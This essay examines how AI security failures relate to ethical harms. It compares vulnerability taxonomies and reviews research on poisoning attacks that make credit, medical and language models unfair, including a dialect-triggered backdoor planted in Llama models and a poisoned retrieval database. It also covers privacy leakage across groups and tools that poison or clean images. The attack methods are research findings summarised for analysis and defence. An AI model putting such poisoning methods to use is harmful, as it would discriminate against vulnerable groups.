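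The lifecycle view in AVID's *Taxonomy Library* has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. They come from CRISP-DM, a widely used process for data mining projects. A complete classification consists of a domain, a category within it and a stage.

The hiring model falls in the ethics domain, under the group fairness subcategory, where AVID (2022) also places its entry on gender bias in bert-base-uncased.

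Choosing the stage is harder. The entry on bert-base-uncased lists the stage as "evaluation". Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a 2025 report that lists "deployment" for a model whose sentiment rating of a neutral sentence about where a film was made changes with the country named. Both biases probably came from the training data, so the stage seems to reflect when someone noticed the problem, not when it arose. A developer who looked under "data preparation" for ways to prevent bias would find neither record.

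The hiring model could also go under "insufficient training data" in security or "data quality issues" in performance. These categories describe the likely cause of the rejections, while group fairness describes their effect. Placing the domains side by side lets an analyst record an ethical failure without claiming there was an attacker, but the boundaries between domains don't follow one consistent rule.

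Amazon's tool might no longer qualify for AVID if it were submitted now. Majumdar explains that since its 2026 rebuild, AVID has covered only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and the systems built on them.

### Objections to AVID

Pispa and Halunen object to AVID's category for a missing global explanation. They accept that being able to explain a system's decisions helps developers and users, but ask what the actual vulnerability is when those decisions can't be explained.

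The objection is sound if a vulnerability has to be exploitable. A candidate who never learns why a model rejected her has a legitimate complaint, but it's hard to see how an outsider could use the missing explanation to attack the system. The category fits AVID's broader definition somewhat better, but a model can make good decisions that nobody can explain, so a missing explanation isn't always a failure in itself. The best defence of the category is that a missing explanation lets other failures persist. Amazon's engineers could remove the biases they found, but they couldn't be sure the model wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

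Pispa and Halunen also find some of AVID's categories too broad, such as environmental safety, and others too narrow, such as excessive queries. These criticisms are fair, since environmental safety could cover anything from a data centre's emissions to a chemical spill, and excessive queries are just one way of abusing an interface.

Pispa and Halunen's most serious objection, that AVID covers only the development phase, is overstated. AVID's current page lists deployment as the sixth stage in its lifecycle view and describes the taxonomy as covering both the development and operation of AI systems. Their example of a problem with no place in the taxonomy, a sensor whose data gets worse over time, could probably go under "data drift" or "data quality issues". Krawczyk and colleagues repeat the objection in 2026, although they reproduce a report whose stage is deployment. The objection is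 still partly right, because the taxonomy has no separate stage for maintaining a system after its launch.

Tuovinen and Halunen examined the AVID database and found problems that a better taxonomy wouldn't fix. Many entries listed as vulnerabilities described single examples and should have been reports. Some text appeared both as a vulnerability and as a report. One entry contained placeholder text instead of details, and another described a completely different case, apparently because of a copying mistake. They also questioned whether a faked video of Ukraine's president belongs in the database. Making and distributing it was ethically questionable, but the AI arguably did what its user wanted, so there was no failure mode to record.

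The numbers support their complaint about vulnerabilities and reports. AVID started with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, according to Majumdar. By early 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities but only 10 reports on its website, so most of the vulnerabilities probably had no report of their own.

AVID's switch to reports partly addresses this problem, and its 2026 rebuild added 277 of them. But AVID has kept the older records as "legacy entries", with a note that they date from when its scope was wider. The note explains why some of them look out of place, but it would not correct an entry that describes the wrong case.

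### The case for AVID's breadth

AVID's *Introduction* presents the database as a bridge between three existing collections: the US National Vulnerability Database, the attacks in MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. A developer deciding whether to use a model could then look up its security flaws and its biases together. AVID is also meant to help communities contest systems that harm them, and to show regulators which organisations cause the most harm.

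The argument about developers is the strongest. A company choosing a language model to screen job applicants needs to know whether a hidden instruction in a résumé can manipulate it and whether it rates women lower than men. If these facts are in separate databases, the company's security staff may find the first and nobody may look for the second. AVID's technical format also helps. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which compares several taxonomies for AI incidents, considers AVID's machine-readable schema its notable advantage because other systems can use and extend it more easily.

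The promise to communities is harder to keep. AVID's entries are mostly about particular models, and a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know which model the employer used. She would find the entry on bert-base-uncased only if she already knew that name.

### Sorting by harm

A catalogue can also start from what happens to people. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) at MIT built one by merging existing classifications of AI risk. Their search returned 17,288 records, from which they selected 43 documents, and they later added 31 that experts recommended up to the end of 2025. They extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, counting each category or subcategory in a framework as a risk. They then adjusted an existing taxonomy to fit the extracted risks and could place 87% of them. The others lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk.

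The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists the resulting seven domains, which contain 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Subdomain 2.2 covers both attacks on AI systems and the vulnerabilities that make them possible. Poisoning, backdoors and hardware Trojans would all go there. Subdomain 2.1, the other half of domain 2, covers loss of privacy, including leaks of trade secrets. Crimes that people commit with AI, such as fraud, are in domain 4 because the AI is the tool and not the target.

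This arrangement separates some different meanings of the same word. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Their taxonomy puts the first under 2.1 and the second mostly under 4.1, which includes malicious surveillance. Lack of transparency is 7.4, and its description includes people's inability to identify and correct errors. That is a reasonable answer to Pispa and Halunen's question about explanations, at least for a catalogue of risks.

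A second taxonomy records the cause of each risk in three fields: whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the result was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. "Intentional" here means the result was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The case of an employer who deliberately builds a model to reject women therefore clearly falls under discrimination, with a human cause and an intentional outcome. Readers can also use the intent field to approximate Microsoft's division without having to look for discrimination in a list of attacks.

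The AI Incident Database has automatically applied both MIT taxonomies to its records. Amazon's tool is under subdomain 1.1, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", with the causal labels "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". Subdomain 1.1 is sensible, though 1.3, on unequal performance across groups, would fit nearly as well because its definition mentions biased training data.

Two of the causal labels are doubtful. The AI Incident Database's *MIT*, a page that defines the fields, gives the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause, which seems to fit what happened at Amazon. It also takes deployment to mean use by end users rather than just by developers. Fortune quotes Amazon as saying that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, which would mean the bias arose before deployment. The incident page instead summarises Amazon as saying that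 recruiters never relied solely on the tool. If recruiters did look at the tool's scores, "post-deployment" is right, and women may have lost jobs because of those scores.

Sorting by harm makes discrimination easy to find. In the AI Incident Database, readers can go straight to the 219 incidents under "discrimination and toxicity", out of 988 with MIT labels, while 76 are under "privacy and security". These counts are a poor guide to which problem is more common, because they partly reflect what journalists report and because software assigned the labels.

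### A taxonomy of 66 harms

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) goes further and leaves technical causes out of its main categories. Khan and Prithula argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability are too narrow for assessing what advanced AI can do to people. Their taxonomy has 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Six categories cover harms to individuals, such as physical or reputational harm, and five cover harms beyond the individual, such as those to ecosystems, companies and political institutions.

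The paper describes its taxonomy as grounded in ethical theories, but the categories draw on existing lists of harms, and the reported method uses the theories mainly to check them. Each category gets a score for each of 11 theories, including utilitarianism and rights-based ethics: 3 if the theory objects directly, 2 if indirectly and 1 if conditionally. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, 2.91, because ten theories object to it directly and one indirectly.

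Khan and Prithula then test whether the averages are statistically significant. This adds very little, because the test compares each average with zero and they never gave a rating below 1, so any combination of their ratings would have passed. The averages also depend on which eleven theories they chose, and a different set could have produced a different order.

The hiring model belongs under "Algorithmic Discrimination & Bias against Individual", a type within financial or occupational harm. That broader category has the second-lowest average, 1.91, and Khan and Prithula rank it last for irreversibility because compensation or a new job can usually repair the damage. That may be true of a lost deposit, but a woman whom a hiring model excludes from her profession at 25 could lose far more than a few months' pay, and another job may not be available if many employers use the same model.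 Khan and Prithula acknowledge that "systemic exclusion" can make such harm last longer, but discrimination still receives the financial category's rating.

Other types could fit, including "Workforce and Employment Harm" and "Political Oppression, Legal Inequality and Injustice". Khan and Prithula say that they designed the types to be mutually exclusive. Their main test was to remove each category in turn and see whether some harm became impossible to express, but this only shows that every category is necessary, not that the categories are mutually exclusive. In practice they allow several labels. Their own example, a student who loses agency because of an automated decision system, directly involves loss of control, but also cognitive manipulation and possibly discrimination.

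Security takes up very little of this taxonomy. "Exposure to cyberattack" is one of 66 types, in the category for digital and technological harm. But the taxonomy can record some consequences of attacks that security lists miss. An analyst can classify the harm from the malicious email that exposed a woman's test results as loss of medical privacy, which is separate from loss of financial privacy. Khan and Prithula also list possible victims, from living individuals and marginalised groups to ecosystems and democratic norms.

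### One record with several labels

The choice of arrangement matters most when someone searches the catalogue:

| Arrangement | Easy to find | Hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| By intent (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Attacks that passwords and permissions won't stop | Discrimination, unless an attacker caused it |
| Side by side (AVID) | Both the security flaws and the biases of a particular model | Links between domains, such as poor data in one and unfairness in another |
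| By domain of risk (Slattery and colleagues) | Cases of discrimination with different causes | Which kind of attack to defend against, since most kinds share one subdomain |
| By type of harm (Khan and Prithula) | What a victim lost | The weakness that someone has to repair |

Security and ethical failures can therefore share a database, but they shouldn't have to share a single set of exclusive categories. The hiring model's failure probably comes from its training data, and it affects women who apply for jobs. An engineer will search by cause and a regulator by effect, so a useful record needs a separate field for each. Majumdar similarly argues that security, policy and engineering teams think in different categories. AVID now offers its own taxonomy as one of several that people can apply to the same evidence.

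The AI Incident Database already works roughly like this. Its entry for Amazon's tool has labels from MIT's taxonomies and from GMF, a scheme that *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes as recording a system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of its failure. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records in the database contain only basic facts, such as the title, date and people harmed, because the taxonomy labels are optional. Automatic labelling fills the gaps with little effort, but the doubtful labels on Amazon's tool, one of the best-documented cases of AI bias, suggest that a person still has to check the results.

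## When does an attack cause an ethical harm?

An attack on an AI system causes an ethical harm when it leads the system to treat people unfairly, reveal their secrets or injure them. Other attacks can harm only a company's finances, as when a competitor copies its model. Most ethics guidelines treat security roughly as a means of preventing other harms.

### Security in ethics guidelines

Security is not one of the eleven principles in the review of 84 guidelines mentioned earlier (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). Transparency appears in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each. The reviewers counted "security" as one of several words that indicate non-maleficence, along with "safety", "harm" and "precaution". A document that only tells developers to avoid harm also counts towards the 60, so that figure doesn't show how many guidelines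 discuss security. Data security also comes up under privacy, which 47 documents mention.

Guidelines differ in how much prominence they give security. Tuovinen and Halunen compare several, including UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. UNESCO combines safety and security in one principle, defining safety as avoiding "unwanted harms" and security as avoiding "vulnerabilities to attack". The EU group puts both under the prevention of harm and adds that systems should not be "open to malicious use".

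Under UNESCO's wording, a loan model that is unfair by accident is at most a safety problem, since nobody attacked it. The EU phrase is also broader because it could cover a system that works as designed for a user with bad intentions, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters.

Tuovinen and Halunen also point out that these guidelines mostly present security as a duty to the people a system affects, whereas companies have traditionally used it to protect their own assets. For a bank, the two aims often coincide. If someone tampers with its loan model to make it approve bad loans, the bank loses money and will probably investigate. If the model instead rejects good applicants from one small group, the bank loses a little interest income and may never notice.

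### Is security necessary, and is it enough?

Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is necessary but not sufficient for several ethical principles, "perhaps even all" of them. They give the example of an attacker who poisons training data to bias a system's decisions.

Security is not sufficient to make a model ethical. Amazon's hiring tool learned to penalise women's résumés although nobody had attacked it. If an employer deliberately builds a model to reject women and protects it well, that security only helps to keep the discrimination in place.

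The "necessary" half needs qualification. A loan model with a flaw that nobody exploits may treat applicants fairly for years, but the bank has no assurance that this will continue once someone has a reason to interfere. It also matters which part of the system is insecure. Copying the model's parameters doesn't change who gets a loan, but editing the training data might.

"Perhaps even all" seems too strong. Solidarity, which only six of the 84 documents mention, mostly concerns the effects of AI on jobs, and a security flaw would probably make little difference to those. Exploiting a flaw may sometimes even protect people, for example from mass surveillance. The claim is most plausible for principles that an attacker can directly undermine, such as fairness, privacy and safety.

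### Poisoning a model to make it unfair

Researchers who studied poisoning used to measure mainly how much accuracy a model lost. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack to widen the gap between two groups instead. They measure the gap by disparate impact:

*D* = (share of the disadvantaged group with a favourable decision) / (share of the advantaged group with a favourable decision)

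A value of 1 means equal treatment. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *D* should be at least 0.8.

The attacker starts with a real record and reverses its label, for example from "repaid" to "defaulted". They then train a model with this record included, measure the gap on separate data, and calculate which small change to the record's other values would widen it most. They repeat these steps until further changes make little difference. Formally, the attacker looks for the record *x* that maximises *L*(*θ*(*x*)), where *θ*(*x*) is the model trained with *x* included and *L* is high when that model wrongly favours the advantaged group. The attacker keeps every value within the range found in the real data.

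Solans and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest. The attack made the models less fair and affected their accuracy less. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the real model and used a substitute to develop the attack, but when more than about 20% of the records were poisoned, this version became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to be noticed. A conventional poisoning attack, designed to reduce accuracy, affected fairness much less, so a defender who tests only against conventional attacks could miss one that targets fairness.

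*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two motives for attacking a model's fairness. An attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or might profit from skewed credit decisions. In the paper's "anchoring" attack, the attacker adds false records that are close to real ones from the same group but have the opposite label, which shifts the model's dividing line between approval and rejection.

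In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) try to push a model towards the most unfair behaviour possible, in which the decision depends only on the applicant's group. They use a substitute model to find people who don't fit that pattern, such as members of the disadvantaged group whom the substitute would approve. They add copies of these people's records labelled as bad risks, retrain and repeat. The table compares their attack with a random anchoring attack on German credit records. The groups are defined by gender, and there are as many poisoned records as genuine ones. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and all changes are in percentage points.

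| Type of model | Accuracy, Chan and Tong | Gap, Chan and Tong | Accuracy, anchoring | Gap, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +27.3 | −6.5 | +4.6 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 | +78.2 | −6.5 | +37.2 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 | +63.7 | −10.0 | −4.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +15.2 | −1.5 | −8.3 |

The newer attack does far more damage to fairness, but Chan and Tong's suggestion that it may go unnoticed is doubtful with this much poisoned data. A bank would surely investigate if its model's accuracy fell by 23.5 points, and few attackers could double the size of its training data. The anchoring attack on logistic regression is arguably more worrying, because a gap of 37 points came with a loss of only 6.5 points of accuracy.

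An attacker who can only change labels can still target a group. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect signs of pneumonia, using 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they picked one of 17 groups defined by age and sex, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". The model then missed more pneumonia in that group, while the model's overall performance stayed about the same.

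The researchers also scored how quickly each group's rate of missed cases diverged from the overall rate as they changed more labels. The score was 3.85 for patients under 20 and 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. The bias generally carried over to two other collections of X-rays, though the researchers couldn't confirm this for patients under 20 because neither collection included any. A hospital that compared missed cases by age and sex would have a good chance of finding such an attack, although the researchers call these attacks undetectable.

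Language models are vulnerable to poisoning too. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained small Llama models on about 4,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones, which paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with racist stereotypes. They then gave the models prompts in that dialect and the same prompts in standard American English. Poisoning raised the larger model's toxicity score from 5.30 to 35.07 for the dialect and from 0.80 to 4.47 for standard English.

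This backdoor uses a dialect as its trigger. The victims supply the trigger whenever they write as they normally do, so the attacker only has to control the training data.

The number of poisoned examples had an irregular effect. With 15,000 ordinary examples, 50 poisoned ones gave the larger model a score of 16.58 for the dialect, but 200 gave it only 2.43. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the smaller model scored 66.1 in the test with 200 poisoned examples, so the evidence on model size is weak.

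Some attackers may not need the training data. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) examines systems that look up documents in a database before answering. Four language models chose biased answers to questions about gender more often when an attacker poisoned the database. ChatGPT-4o-mini had been the fairest of the four, and its fairness score fell to 0.294.

### Unequal exposure to privacy attacks

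A privacy attack can also be unfair without the attacker intending it, because some people's records are easier to detect than others'. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured this for membership inference by attacking each subgroup separately in six real datasets on subjects such as credit, criminal justice and health care. Minority subgroups consistently leaked more membership information.

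They explain this by comparing a model's output for a person when it has trained on that person's record with its output when it has not. The bigger the difference, the easier the attack. Under simplifying assumptions, this difference is roughly

Δ ≈ *c* / *n*

where *n* is the number of training records from the person's group and *c* depends on the record and the model. All else being equal, a record from a group of 100 leaves ten times the trace of a record from a group of 1,000, because it makes up a larger share of what the model can learn about the group. This assumes that each group mainly influences its own part of the model, which will often be only partly true.

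Group size only partly explains why some groups leak more private information. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) examines models that learn misleading shortcuts, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. Models tend to memorise examples that don't fit the shortcut, such as water birds on land, and those groups leaked more. In one dataset, however, the level of memorisation was similar for all groups.

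An attack can expose some minorities more than average and others less. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) tested explanations that show people the training records that most influenced a decision. In a dataset used to predict income, when each explanation showed ten records, the chance of exposing someone was 28% overall, 48% for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 19% for Black people. The figure for Black people was probably lower because few of them in the data had high incomes, so the model could predict their incomes from a general pattern and relied less on memorising individuals.

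An attack's average success rate can hide these risks. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports attacks that succeeded almost perfectly against individual patients even when the average result was close to guessing. The attacks succeeded disproportionately often against under-represented groups, defined by characteristics such as race, insurance or disease.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that how clearly chest X-ray data revealed a patient's race, sex and age barely predicted whether a model would leak that the patient was in its training data. They trained sets of 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Removing much of the demographic information reduced age-related gaps in missed diagnoses but left the leakage unchanged.

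The model's design had a far larger effect on how well the attacks worked. The researchers scored attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the same X-ray data, attacks scored 0.694 against a simple model and 0.907 against a more complex one, although the two models were about equally good at diagnosis. A hospital therefore has to check fairness and privacy separately, since fixing one may not improve the other.

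### Two ways for a loan model to go wrong

In an invented example, a bank receives 9,000 loan applications a year from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group 60% of applicants would repay, and the model approves exactly those people, 5,400 from group A and 600 from group B.

In the first version, the bank retrains the model on new data in which the few records from group B come from a town where a factory had just closed. The model learns to treat people with similar records as bad risks and approves only 420 of the 1,000. In the second version, a rival lender wants those customers and slips false records of defaults into the data. The model approves the same 420 people from group B. Nothing changes for group A.

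Either way, 180 people who would have repaid don't get a loan. If each of them borrows elsewhere and pays $500 more in interest, they lose $90,000 between them. Group B's approval rate is now 42% against 60% for group A, so *D* is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. An analyst would record the two versions differently depending on the taxonomy:

| Taxonomy | Unrepresentative data | Poisoned data |
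|---|---|---|
| NIST | No entry | Integrity violation by poisoning |
| Microsoft and Harvard's failure modes | No good match | Poisoning |
| Pispa and Halunen | Training phase, damage to fairness, undirected | Training phase, damage to fairness, directed |
| MIT's risk domains | Discrimination, unintentional | Discrimination or an attack on an AI system, intentional |

A regulator who used NIST's taxonomy to count unfair lending would miss the first 180 people. The regulator might well miss the second 180 too, because the poisoning looks like ordinary bias until somebody discovers it, and only then does it get an entry.

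### Detection, blame and remedy

If the bank monitors only overall accuracy, it sees a fall of 1.8 percentage points, because the model is now wrong about 180 of 10,000 applicants. The bank could easily attribute this to a change in the economy. Comparing approval rates by group would reveal the problem immediately, whatever the cause.

Better measures of overall performance won't necessarily reveal an attack's ethical harm. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a covert attack on systems that learn from the rewards of their own past choices. The attack mainly harms fairness and has little effect on the usual measure of performance, although it assumes an unusually well-informed attacker.

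Finding the cause is harder. The bank can trace where its records came from, or remove suspicious ones and see whether the gap closes. False labels may look like accidental errors, especially in medicine, where doctors often disagree and software assigns some of the labels. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study in which two defences against a similar attack failed and a third had moderate to high success.

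An outside audit may not show whether a model is fair if the organisation being audited chooses the evidence. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) analyses how an organisation could adjust the sample it gives to auditors so that its model passes a fairness test while the sample still looks statistically normal. Here the system's owner, whom attack taxonomies usually treat as the victim, is the one deceiving others.

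The rival lender deserves most of the blame in the second version, but the bank shares it because in both versions it put a model into use without comparing results by group, a check that would have caught either problem. Under American employment law, results have long mattered as well as intentions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled against a hiring process because of its unequal effects, even though the process didn't use race directly.

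In both cases, the bank should reconsider the rejected applications and perhaps compensate the applicants, but the technical repairs differ. After the accident, the bank should collect more representative records from group B or reweight the existing ones. After the attack, it has to delete the false records and close the route by which they got in, or the rival can add more.

Some defences limit how much any one source can influence the model. *Fairis* (2026) does this for models that several organisations train together. It cites an attack that increased the disparity between groups in such a model by 90% and that an earlier fairness method failed to contain. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes adjusting the limit on each record's influence according to the person's group. This narrowed the differences in privacy exposure between groups without making the models much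 less useful.

### When the attacker should matter

An attacker's presence matters most for predicting what will happen next. When the cause is a rival lender rather than unrepresentative data, the rival can study the bank's correction, switch to another group or wait until the bank stops checking. The bank therefore has good reason to involve its security staff in that case, and possibly the police.

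Whether an attack caused the harm should not affect whether anyone records it or how quickly the bank acts. A company with a round-the-clock team for attacks and an annual review for fairness could fix the problem in a week if an attack caused it but leave it for a year otherwise, even though the same people are turned away in both cases.

Bias that arose by accident can also become a security vulnerability. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits demographic bias already present in a deployed model, without access to its training data or parameters. If a fraudster discovered that the bank's model was lenient towards applicants who looked like group A, he could make his own application resemble theirs. The bank's security team would then have a reason to fix the bias, even if it had never considered fairness part of its job.

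## When do security and ethics conflict?

Security and ethics can conflict when the attacker has the better moral claim, as a peaceful protester might when hiding from a police camera. They can also conflict when a protective measure causes ethical harm, such as making a model less accurate for a minority.

### Disguises against facial recognition

A facial recognition system compares an image of a face with images of known people. Anyone can defeat it by covering their face, but Tuovinen and Halunen also list methods that leave the face visible, such as 3D-printed spectacle frames and stickers on a hat or on the skin. Like the altered stop signs, these methods exploit weaknesses in the model, and NIST's taxonomy would class them as evasion.

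The argument for the person wearing the disguise has three premises:

1. People have a right to privacy, which includes some control over who identifies them in public.
2. The system identifies them without their consent, and they have no practical way to refuse.
3. They are not hiding a crime, and the disguise harms nobody else.

If all three are true, the wearer is only opting out of data collection that they never agreed to. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that supports the second premise. Clearview AI built a face-search application from images on the public internet, and people who wanted to opt out had to send the company a picture of their government ID.

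A police force could dispute each premise. It could argue that other people's safety sometimes outweighs privacy in public places. If an elected authority approved the cameras, the public has consented through its representatives and can withdraw that consent, as several American cities did when they banned their police from using the technology. The police also can't check the third premise, because the system can't distinguish a protester from a bank robber wearing the same spectacles.

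The reply about consent is strong where courts and legislatures really supervise the cameras, but weak when a private landlord runs them and weaker still when an authoritarian government does. The point about bank robbers is true, but it applies equally to scarves and sunglasses. It is a better reason to ban disguises at a border checkpoint than in the street.

### Artists who poison image generators

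Nightshade is a free tool from the University of Chicago for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It changes a picture in ways that people can hardly see. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate their subject or style with something unrelated.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) explains why this can work against models trained on billions of images. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed control of nearly 20% of the training data, which no artist could achieve. But only a small part of the data concerns any one subject, so corrupting the model's response to a single prompt takes far fewer images, and fewer than 100 were enough in the paper's tests.

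The artists' argument needs four premises, and a developer has an answer to each:

| Artists' premise | Developer's reply |
|---|---|
| Artists are entitled to decide whether a company trains on their work. | Copyright law may allow it, for instance as fair use in the United States. |
| Companies can ignore requests to opt out, and nothing happens to them. | Some companies do respect such requests, and the rest are a matter for courts and legislators. |
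| Nightshade only affects those who take images without permission. | It also affects people who use the finished model and never took anything. |
| The damage is proportionate, because it makes unlicensed training more expensive and licensing more attractive. | The same tool would work for someone who just wanted to sabotage a competitor. |

The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) illustrates the complaint about consent. Its writer discovered that a training set included some of their own images, without payment or approval. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that even if scraping is lawful, artists have no duty to cooperate with it. This seems right, just as a painter may put paintings in a public square behind dark glass even if a shop is free to photograph them.

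The third premise is the weakest. A disguise affects one person's entry in a police database, whereas a poisoned model can give wrong pictures to anyone who uses it. Some critics liken Nightshade to a cyberattack. DailyAI quotes the team's reply that the goal "is not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. Vassilev and colleagues accept that such tools are meant to protect copyright, but warn that malicious people could use them to do harm. Each use should therefore be judged separately, since someone who poisons their own drawings has a stronger case than someone who poisons a thousand stock photographs.

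### How long the protection lasts

The University of Cambridge reports almost nine million downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that makes an artist's style harder to copy. But researchers have since found ways to remove both tools' protections.

Because anyone can download the tools, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) could use them in *LightShed* to produce protected images and train a model to recognise the pattern the tools leave. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the method to both tools, describes how LightShed then cleans an image. It estimates the alteration *δ* in an image *x* and subtracts it to get *x* − *δ*. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones.

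Detecting Nightshade wouldn't by itself defeat the artists' purpose. Shan and colleagues argue that a developer who filters out Nightshade images has done what the artists asked, so the tool would work as a "do not train" label. LightShed threatens that purpose because it also makes the images usable for training again. However, a company that detects Nightshade and strips it out can no longer say it didn't know the artist objected.

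More recent attacks on image protection don't need a specialised tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to ordinary image models with a prompt such as "Denoise this image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes. The six did not include Nightshade, but they did include Mist, which also aims to prevent style copying. The researchers then tried to design protection that would resist their attack, but the same models removed that too. More capable image models removed protection better, so the problem will probably get worse. An artist has only one chance to protect an image, because anyone can save a copy and wait for a better removal method.

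Protection also varies between artworks before anyone tries to remove it. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six methods for preventing style copying to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the resulting imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. When they used the same method and strength for every artwork, 17.8% were unprotected by one measure of style. Choosing a method and strength for each artwork reduced this to 3.8%, with the protection equally visible on average. But when the imitator used strong removal methods, no setting protected many artworks. The tool's most useful feature may be that it warns artists when it can't protect a picture, before they post it.

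These results weaken the argument that Nightshade will push companies towards licensing, since cleaning images may cost less than licensing them, but they don't affect the artists' right to try it.

### Who counts as the attacker

Shan and colleagues call an artist who uses Nightshade the "attacker", while Pleimling and colleagues call an artist who protects a picture the "defender" and treat whoever removes the protection as the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call LightShed a "depoisoning attack", but an AI company could use it to clean training data, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the defences against poisoning.

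Albert and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the usual meaning of "attacker" favours the system's owner. Security researchers apply the term to anyone who interferes with a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including thieves, pro-democracy protesters, and academics who want to know whose data a model was trained on. In 2019, the American defence research agency DARPA announced that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", but did not specify by whom. Siva Kumar, a co-author of the 2020 paper, was also the first author of the 2019 list that separates failures by whether an adversary caused them.

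Their paper gives three examples of attacks that could be socially useful:

- Membership inference could reveal whether a company used someone's photograph to build a facial recognition system, which might help that person bring a court case.
- Photographers could alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them.
- Attacks that extract information from a credit model could show whether it relies on race or gender, when outsiders have no other way to find out.

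A defence against any of these attacks blocks its good uses along with its bad ones. Protection against membership inference stops a person from gathering evidence that a company trained a model on their photograph, but it also stops a stranger from learning that a neighbour was in a hospital's training data. A legal right to be told by the company whether it used the photograph would help the photographed person without exposing the patient.

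Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could make surveillance worse. Protesters wear masks, so the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the model, and the state responds with a publicly available toolkit for making models more robust. When the protesters try specially made spectacles, the state stops using face recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. This is a scenario rather than evidence, and Albert and colleagues admit that it may seem far-fetched. A government might well adopt gait recognition even if nobody wore a mask.

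They recommend that companies refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against protesters, and that products record how people use them. They draw these ideas from efforts to control commercial spyware, where, they concede, it has been difficult to prevent abuses through voluntary measures.

There is some evidence that "attacker" carries a moral judgement and is not just a technical term for one side in a game. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) studied 88 statements from papers on attacks and defences, in which researchers discussed the wider effects of their work. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had begun to require such statements. The study found the assumption that making models robust is good in itself, whatever the model is for, in 62 statements, and the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders good in 38. Only 8 rejected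 the latter assumption, and the other 42 gave no clear indication.

The numbers have limits because 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated the paper's conclusions and may be weak evidence of what the authors believe. The four researchers also settled their disagreements by discussion and had already argued for socially beneficial attacks. Still, the result suggests that the word carries a judgement for many specialists.

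*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes a research field for attacks that serve human rights or other humanitarian purposes and introduce no new harm to society. The last condition is hard to meet. A disguise worn at a protest might satisfy it, but Nightshade might not if the model it poisoned had many innocent users.

### Explanations that help attackers

Explaining decisions makes an AI system more transparent, but explanations can also help attackers. If a bank tells rejected applicants that time in their current job counted most, a fraudster learns which answer to falsify.

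Tuovinen and Halunen cite research showing that explanation methods make AI systems more susceptible to attacks that degrade their performance or infer sensitive information. For example, the explanations discussed earlier that show people influential training records can reveal sensitive information about the people those records belong to.

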